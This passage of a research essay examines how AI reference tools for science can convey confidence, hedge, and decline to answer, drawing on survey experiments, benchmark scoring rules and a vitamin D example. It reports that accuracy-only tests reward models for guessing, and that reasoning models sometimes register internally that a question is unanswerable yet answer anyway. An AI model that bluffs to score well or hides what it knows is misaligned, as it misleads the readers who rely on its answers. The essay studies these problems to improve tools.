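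Rewording the claim as "the supplement shortens colds" doesn't necessarily help, because checking the calibration still requires someone to label the claim true or false. Mohri and Hashimoto define a claim as correct if a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, supports it. A confidence score calibrated this way predicts whether the claim agrees with the reference, even where the reference is wrong.

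Semantic entropy can also be either high or low when the evidence is mixed. In the earlier example, three of six trials of a supplement found an effect. If five of ten answers say that the supplement works and five say that it doesn't, the entropy is 0.69, but if all ten say that the trials conflict, it is zero. The second set of answers describes the evidence correctly, so a tool that labelled low entropy "high confidence" would put that label on a question that science has not settled. To describe the evidence, the tool would need a separate marker based on the number, size and quality of the trials and on whether they agree.

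## How readers respond to confidence markers

Some scientific fields have agreed on fixed wording for reporting uncertain findings. A reference tool could use that wording to describe how uncertain the evidence is, and researchers have already tested how the public interprets some of it.

### How scientists word their doubt

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. The likelihood scale assigns each term a range of probabilities.

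| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level, authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. A confidence level is not a probability, and authors should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. For the supplement in the earlier example, where three of six small trials found an effect, an author following these rules would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability.

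Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if negative results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The levels have no numerical ranges. "Low certainty" means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, not that the treatment probably doesn't work.

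Both systems describe the uncertainty of the evidence, on the assumption that the authors read the studies correctly. A tool that copies "high certainty" from a review may take it from the wrong outcome, and neither system has a term for this error.

### What readers make of the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each sentence conveyed. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent.

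Half the participants had the IPCC's table of terms available. The others saw the range beside the term each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Showing the range beside the term roughly doubled the share of estimates within the intended range, from 19 to 37 per cent for "very likely" and from 16 to 32 per cent for "very unlikely". Even then, nearly two thirds of the estimates for "very likely" fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some participants may have given their own view of the climate instead of interpreting the sentence.

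Readers can misjudge how reliable a tool's claims are even when the tool is well calibrated. If 95 per cent of the claims it calls "very likely" are true, and readers take the phrase to mean 70 per cent, they expect six times as many errors as there are. Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range with the term, and redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage. With cut-offs based on American participants' everyday use of the words, about 40 per cent of British and Australian estimates fell in the right range, compared with 26 per cent under the IPCC's definitions.

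Chatbots express confidence in looser phrases that nobody has defined. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question when it began with a particular phrase. They relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 per cent of those that began "I am certain it's". The figure was 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 per cent for "I'm pretty confident it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so they are rough. Still, few writers would expect "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" to differ so much, and a language model may choose between them for reasons of style.

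### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Many scientists and journalists worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower".

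The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments as standardised differences from the group that saw no uncertainty. A standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
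| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A range therefore reduced trust very little, while a vague sentence reduced it moderately, mostly in the number itself. This is partly reasonable, because the unemployment range extended less than 5 per cent either way, but "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything, so a reader may imagine a larger error. Yet changing the phrase to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed, and neither did halving or doubling the width of the range. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, so a tool that adds such words throughout its answers may not be alerting readers to uncertainty.

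In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a live article in October 2019 saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: the figure alone, the figure with the word "estimated", or the figure with that word and a range (3.9 per cent, between 3.7 and 4.1). Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain (a standardised difference of 0.19), but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the other readers did.

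Only the first experiment included scientific topics, namely global temperature and the number of tigers left in India, and people reacted to them much as they did to unemployment. All the figures came from official reports, so we can't be sure that readers would be as forgiving of uncertainty from a chatbot. Admitting uncertainty didn't significantly raise trust in any of the experiments, so developers shouldn't expect it to make readers trust their tools more.

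### Hedges in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges, meaning phrases that express doubt, in AI answers. They asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the internet. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers adapted from real Copilot answers and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, chosen at random, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

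| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy came from questions that the AI got wrong, so the hedges reduced overreliance, but they didn't eliminate it, since people without the AI still did best on those questions. Participants also said they relied on the AI less when an answer had a hedge. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own search for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of the rest.

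Random hedges helped even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, because the AI was wrong half the time and extra doubt was often justified. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points and raised it by 15.2 in the same two cases. If those effects held for a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, random hedges would lower its users' accuracy by about two points in the first person and nine in the impersonal form. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and people would probably react differently to a more accurate tool, but the results suggest that the benefit of hedging depends on which answers are hedged.

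The team also asked participants why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Those who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to mention conflicting information or a hard question (52 per cent, compared with 41). Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to mention the AI's limitations (21 per cent, compared with 7). To some extent, people took "it's not clear" as a sign of uncertain evidence and "I'm not sure" as a sign of the AI's limitations. A tool could use each form consistently for one kind of doubt, but most readers did not distinguish the two reliably enough for grammar alone to convey the difference.

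### Long answers and matched wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people can tell from an ordinary answer how likely it is to be right. In the main experiments, 301 people estimated the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a set that covers science and many other subjects, while GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

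People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between people's calibration and the model's the "calibration gap". The choice of questions probably widened this gap. The researchers picked questions to cover a range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55 per cent of them correctly, and participants may have expected easier questions.

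People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to explain by the choice of questions. The model's token probabilities gave an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance), but people's estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. People who rated their knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the rest.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write each explanation at three lengths and three levels of confidence. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. People trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This matters for science tools, whose answers tend to be long.

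As expected, people gave the lowest estimates after "I am not sure" and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, for example where "I am not sure" went with a low token probability. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

This result comes from a simulation, because no participant used a tool that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. The result is also nearly inevitable, since readers' estimates will improve if they follow the wording and the wording follows a fairly good confidence score. The simulation does show that ordinary words can convey the score to readers without losing much information, which the survey of IPCC terms gave some reason to doubt.

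Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording improved their estimates but did not make these answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Kim's participants could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

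### Marking words, reasoning steps or whole answers

A long answer can contain both sound and doubtful claims, so it seems natural to mark the doubtful ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with 192 people, nearly all of them graduates. The study used eight hard medical questions, and the AI was again wrong on four. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web.

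The first group saw no markers. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| What the markers described | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
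|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word-level shading was the only display that changed agreement. It increased agreement with both right answers (89 per cent, compared with 83 without markers) and wrong ones (57 per cent, compared with 52). One possible reason is that the model can easily predict most words in a fluent sentence, so most of the answer is unshaded and looks reassuring. Some participants found the shading distracting and called it "visual noise".

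The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking. With it, participants opened a link for an estimated 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without markers, and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 34. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. Participants' accuracy was about the same with the diagram as without markers, so checking less did little harm here, but perhaps only because the questions were too hard for checking to help. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got half the answers right.

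The displays differed in more than the size of the marked unit. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two used scores that the model stated, and only the third group got a diagram. We therefore can't tell whether people reacted to the level of detail, the quality of the scores or the diagram. The team also deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, as overconfident as current models tend to make them. Better-calibrated scores might have improved accuracy.

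### The arguments over hedging

The argument for confidence markers is that people accept too many wrong answers by default, and a few words can change this. Kim's experiment on medical questions, where mistakes could matter, directly supports this argument. Markers also let readers focus their effort on the claims that need it.

How much effort it saves depends on how selectively the tool uses it:

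odds of being wrong, given a marker = prior odds × P(marker | wrong) ÷ P(marker | right)

Suppose 10 claims in 100 are wrong, and the tool marks six of the wrong claims and nine of the 90 true ones as uncertain. A marked claim then has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, and a reader who checks the 15 marked claims will look at six of the ten errors. If the tool marks every claim, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and the reader has to check all 100 claims or guess, as visitors to the Galactica demo did.

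Developers have a reason to hedge everything, because hedges protect them from blame. Some of Kim's participants suspected this, and one thought that the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility". Participants in the first-person group caught more of the AI's unhedged errors than those who saw no hedges (44 per cent, compared with 33), though the impersonal group did not. Frequent hedges might therefore keep people alert, but each person saw only eight answers, and the effect would probably fade with daily use. Many of Villavicencio's participants already checked answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes, so they would learn nothing new from a general warning.

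Critics of confidence markers also argue that readers will leave a tool that marks its uncertainty for one that sounds surer. Some evidence supports this. First-person hedges made Kim's participants less willing to use the AI, and one participant called it "very non-committal". Li and Aral found that highlighting doubtful statements lowered trust in AI search. But an AI that is wrong half the time deserves less trust, so some of this loss is what markers are meant to produce. A good tool could lose trust unfairly, though the experiments on official figures suggest that a numerical range would keep the loss small. I still think commercial pressure might lead developers to leave markers out, but it gives readers little reason to want that.

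The objection that a marker can replace checking is harder to answer. Link clicks fell with the diagram, and one of Kim's participants wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." On average, groups that saw hedges found unhedged errors no more convincing than the group that saw none, but the hedges were random, so people had no reason to rely on their absence. Good markers would give them a reason. In the example above, only four of the 85 unmarked claims are wrong, so readers would sensibly stop checking them and miss all four. Those four could well be errors that the model repeats every time, since comparing its answers can't reveal them.

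## When the tool should decline to answer

A tool with a usable confidence estimate can withhold a doubtful answer instead of marking it as uncertain. Withholding a wrong answer keeps it from misleading the reader, but the reader also loses any right answers the tool withholds.

### Abstention and policy refusals

A tool should abstain when it lacks the information to answer, whereas a policy refusal depends on the topic. If a tool can't find a safe dose of a drug for infants, it should decline to give one until its search turns up a good trial. If its developers have ruled out questions about making nerve agents, it should refuse them however good its sources are. Galactica's topic filter produced only policy refusals.

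A tool may decline to answer because it lacks the information or because a filter blocks the question. If it shows "I can't help with that" in both cases, readers can't tell whether to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. Developers who count the two kinds of refusal together also can't tell whether their tool lacks information or has an overly broad filter.

### When an answer is worth giving

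Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for tests that also works as a rule for tools. Each question states a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

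With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the tool should decline. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it should answer. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. *Nature* later published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which has 3.)

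A developer can set t, the minimum confidence at which the tool answers, by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. Suppose that, compared with no answer, a right answer saves a reader ten minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. The harm is three times the benefit, so t is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, t is 0.99. These thresholds assume that the reader accepts the answer unchecked. If she can check it against a quotation in half a minute, a wrong answer does much less harm, and the tool can reasonably answer at a lower confidence.

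### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which amounts to setting the confidence threshold t at zero. Any guess with some chance of being right then scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 times, so it still scores better on average than "I don't know". On a four-option multiple-choice question, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

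Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies out of 10. Under WildBench's instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and which models to release. The researchers argue that this is why models still guess after later training, even though developers have ways to reduce guessing.

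Their theory also applies to the first stage of training, when a model learns only to predict text. After this stage, the model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. This doesn't easily explain why models often fabricate references, since authors publicise their papers and most titles should appear several times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do, which is also the argument for retrieval.

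The same paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini was told always to guess, it got 21.8 per cent right and 76.7 per cent wrong, so about nine in ten of the answers it had withheld would probably have been wrong.

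### Objections to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the view that language models hallucinate because of how they are rewarded. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most language models, always computes another token and has no mechanism for withholding output, so rewards can change how it hallucinates but can't remove the cause. They propose an external program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail.

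A language model can output "I don't know" like any other text, and GPT-5-mini did so mostly where its guesses would have been wrong. Abstention that follows the model's accuracy is useful to a reader even if, as Ackermann and Emanuilov argue, it is only another learned pattern. Their argument that incentives alone won't eliminate hallucination is stronger. Their oracle prevented every false answer in their tests, but it needs a store of facts that already covers the question, and no such store exists for unsettled science.

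Naboulsi objects more narrowly that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Comparing o4-mini with GPT-5-mini doesn't separate them either, since the two models differ in many ways. Experiments that change only the reward are better evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

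Even if the tests changed, human raters would still prefer confident answers, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. Large penalties for wrong answers also require accurate answer keys. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, contain errors. If the key were wrong for each of these, a model that answered everything correctly would score 0.935 − 0.065 × 19 = −0.30 at a threshold of 0.95, where each wrong answer loses 19 points. A model that declined every question would score 0.

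A model also may not respond to a penalty stated in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose, even when told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. The researchers then made that decision for the models by applying the answering rule to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score considerably. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale where always declining scores 0 and always being wrong scores about −1.

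Even with the rule, all ten models scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored better. Most were so overconfident that answers that were unlikely to be right passed the threshold. A developer therefore needs both to apply the rule in software and to give it calibrated confidence estimates.

Other results are more favourable to the models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would abstain in all four models tested. Both findings can hold if confidence affects which questions a model declines while its cut-off stays nearly fixed. In the *Nature* paper's experiments, four leading models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they too should have declined more often.

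### Fewer answers and fewer errors

Two numbers describe how a tool abstains:

share answered = (right + wrong) ÷ all questions

error rate among answers = wrong ÷ (right + wrong)

The error rate and the share of questions answered are each misleading alone. For example, a tool that correctly answers one easy question and declines the other 99 has no errors. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore does not count a low share of questions answered as a failure without also reporting the error rate.

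*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a simple rule for when to decline. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the software gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined. The figures below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by about a point.

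| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

With the method, every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good (10 ÷ 19). This corresponds to a threshold of only 0.34, and wrong answers to most scientific questions do at least that much harm.

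Some early science tools could already decline to answer. PaperQA2, a 2024 rival to OpenScholar, could choose "insufficient information" on LitQA2, a multiple-choice test about the biology literature. Its developers reported both precision (the share of its answers that were right) and accuracy (the share of all questions it got right). *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports that human annotators averaged 73.8 per cent precision and 67.7 per cent accuracy, so they answered roughly nine questions in ten. PaperQA2 had significantly higher precision and about the same accuracy, so it must have declined more often than the annotators, mainly on questions it would have got wrong. There were only nine annotators, so "superhuman" is a strong word for the result.

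*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that had to support each answer with a quotation, which software confirmed was verbatim. Human raters judged whether quotations supported the answers, and their judgments trained a reward model to score new answers and their quotations. GopherCite could decline to answer when the score was low, which improved the quality of the answers it did give. For a scientific reference tool, this score is a better basis for declining than the model's general confidence, because the tool then withholds claims that a reader couldn't verify.

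### Questions without an answer

The questions in SimpleQA and LitQA2 have answers. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes such questions from those where declining is the correct response, because nobody knows the answer or the question is faulty.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Extra training for reasoning made abstention 24 per cent worse on average, and worse even in mathematics and science, where developers concentrate that training.

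The incentive to guess is one possible explanation. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes reinforcement learning on a set of school mathematics problems in which a reply without the matching number gets no reward, so "This problem has no solution" scores the same as a wrong number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models registered internally whether a problem was solvable but did not express this in their answers. If so, better training might fix the fault without giving the models new knowledge. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

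Faulty questions usually call for more than "I don't know". If a question rests on a false premise, a good tool points it out, as with the nonexistent placebo arm in ResearchQA's example. If the question concerns a drug sold in two formulations, the tool asks which one the user means.

### Scores for the models of late 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and science, and the models get no search tools. The instructions tell a model to answer only if it is confident. The score is

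100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer thus loses as many points as a right one gains, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The scale runs from −100 to 100. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 had one of the highest accuracies, 39 per cent, but gave a wrong answer to 81 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

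Scores have risen steeply since then. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the original questions with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, it ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67. That model answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it gets about 12 per cent wrong and either declines or is partly right on about 9 per cent.

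The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. With a penalty of 9, they would score −29, which is worse than declining every question, though the model might decline more often if the instructions stated that penalty. Its progress also seems to come more from knowledge than from declining when it should, since it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon does so for only 4 per cent of such questions, so at most about 4 per cent of all its replies are wrong. For a tool that reports drug doses, this low error rate may matter more than the overall score.

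A low rate alone proves little, however. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original version of the test, 1 per cent, but it is a very small model and must have declined nearly everything. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and few wrong answers may suit tools that can search. In such a tool, "I don't know" can prompt a search, and the reader sees a refusal only if the search also fails.

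### What readers lose when a tool declines

The most obvious drawback of declining to answer is that the tool withholds some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers per 100 this way in the consistency experiment. The withheld answers are probably concentrated in obscure topics, where models are least sure. If so, someone who asks about a rare disease would get the most refusals and have the fewest other sources.

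Users may also leave a tool that often declines to answer. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* predicts that users would rapidly abandon ChatGPT if it declined 30 per cent of their questions. Its evidence is an anecdote from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with the display when it flagged uncertain readings, even though the confident ones sometimes proved inaccurate. The 30 per cent figure is also shaky because it comes from the theory about arbitrary facts, and many people use ChatGPT for drafting and other tasks that don't depend on such facts.

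The article has a stronger point about computation, since answering twice and comparing the answers takes three calls to the model instead of one. It accepts that the extra computation is worthwhile in fields such as medical diagnosis, where errors have serious consequences. Many uses of a scientific reference tool are closer to medical diagnosis than to casual chat.

Still, a reader can lose the benefit of abstention by taking her questions to another tool. Gemini 3 Pro's 19 avoided errors per 100 questions become about 19 wrong answers if she asks a tool that has the same knowledge but always guesses. She keeps the benefit only if she leaves those questions open or finds a better source. A refusal that names a relevant database or review, unlike a bare one, helps her find that source.

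### Partial answers

A tool can often decline just part of a question. Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out doubtful details, hedging and asking questions as alternatives to "I don't know", and they contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". The answering rule applies to each version of an answer. Suppose a tool is 55 per cent sure that a drug's half-life is six hours and 90 per cent sure that it is between four and eight. If the threshold t is 0.75, the tool should give the range and leave out the exact figure.

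An answer can also be too vague to be useful, such as "between a minute and a year", even if it is almost certainly right. A scoring rule should therefore give more credit for precision, which current tests barely do. In AA-Omniscience, the expected answer to a question about the heating value of coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The reply "25" counts as partly correct, which adds nothing to the score, so the model would have scored the same by declining.

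A tool that must decline the whole question can still explain what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model to give a clarification after a refusal. A tool that searches can list the papers it found and say which part of the question they do not answer.

### "No studies found" and "I could not find out"

Readers can take the lack of an answer as evidence. For example, if a tool has nothing to report about a drug's risks in pregnancy, some readers will conclude that there are none. The tool's wording has to prevent this and distinguish between situations that call for different actions.

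| What happened | Suitable wording | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The search worked and found no trial | "I found no trials of this drug in children. I searched PubMed on 5 December." | Treat the question as probably untested |
| The search failed, or the papers were behind a paywall | "I could not find out whether trials in children exist. The search did not finish." | Search elsewhere |
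| Trials exist and found no benefit | "Four trials tested this drug in children, and none found a benefit." | Weigh the evidence against the drug |
| The topic is off limits | "I don't answer questions on this topic." | Stop rephrasing the question |

A tool that could not find out whether studies exist should say so, rather than report "No studies found", which is a claim about the literature and can be false. A doctor who reads that claim may treat a child as if no trial existed, when a trial has already shown the dose to be harmful. As with hedges, a change of grammar alone is too weak a signal, so the tool should explain in full why it could not find out.

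How much an empty search proves depends on how good the search is. Suppose that trials in children exist for half of all drugs, and that the search finds one 80 per cent of the time when it exists. After an empty search, the chance that a trial exists is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17 per cent

If the search covers only open-access papers and finds existing trials 30 per cent of the time, the chance is 41 per cent. "No studies found" would be true in both cases, but in the second it would mislead most readers, and the tool should say that it could not find out. Developers can estimate the search's success rate by testing it on questions for which they know trials exist. The software also records whether a search returned nothing or did not finish, so it can use that record to choose the wording instead of leaving the model to explain the lack of results.

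## Combining citations, confidence markers and refusals in one answer

Someone who asks a tool whether vitamin D supplements prevent acute respiratory infections, such as colds, flu and pneumonia, needs to know what the trials found, how strong the evidence is, and whether the tool has reported it correctly. This is a good test question because the published answer has changed, but the older papers are still real sources that a tool can cite.

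### How the answer changed

A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials. The meta-analyses here report an odds ratio, which is the odds of infection among people given vitamin D divided by the odds among those not given it. A ratio below 1 means infection was less likely in the vitamin D group. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.

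*Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory tract infections* (Martineau, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2017) concluded that vitamin D was safe and protective, and rated the evidence as high quality. Of five earlier meta-analyses, two had found protection and three had found no significant effect. An update in 2021 still found protection. *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections* (Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues, 2025) added three newer trials, one with 15,804 participants, and no longer found a significant effect.

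| Published | Trials | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Fewer people infected per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25 | 0.88 (0.81–0.96) | 3.2 (1.0–5.2) |
| 2021 | 37 | 0.92 (0.86–0.99) | 2.1 (0.3–3.8) |
| 2025 | 40 | 0.94 (0.88–1.00) | 1.5 (0–3.2) |

The last column is calculated from the odds ratios, assuming that 49.6 per cent of people would get an infection without vitamin D, as in the placebo groups of the 2025 analysis.

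The conclusion changed from "protects" to "no significant protection" between 2021 and 2025, although the estimate hardly moved. The conclusion also depends on the statistical model. The main 2025 analysis allowed the true effect to differ between trials and gave a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. When Jolliffe and colleagues assumed a single true effect, the p-value was 0.047. They also lowered their rating of the evidence to moderate because small trials with unfavourable results may be missing.

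### Four ways to answer

A tool that learned the 2017 result could write this:

> Yes. Vitamin D helps the body make antimicrobial peptides in response to viruses and bacteria. Supplements are safe and protect against acute respiratory infections. People who are very deficient benefit most.

A reader who doesn't know the literature can't tell that this is out of date. An answer that began "No, large trials have found no benefit" would read just as well.

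With citations, the same answer becomes:

> Yes. Vitamin D helps the body make antimicrobial peptides in response to viruses and bacteria. *Source: Martineau 2017, introduction.* Supplements are safe and protect against acute respiratory infections. *Source: Martineau 2017, abstract.* People who are very deficient benefit most. *Source: Martineau 2017, abstract.*

Citation recall and precision are both 100 per cent. A reader who opens the paper will find that it supports every sentence, and will probably trust the answer more. The only clue is the paper's date, and even that can disappear if the tool cites a recent review instead. *The Modulatory Role of Vitamin D in the Molecular Mechanisms of Sepsis*, from August 2026, presents the 2017 finding as evidence that vitamin D helps the body resist respiratory viruses. Another review from the same month, *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted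 Repletion*, says the 2025 result is a reason not to recommend vitamin D to the general population for this purpose. The tool's answer depends on which review the search ranks higher.

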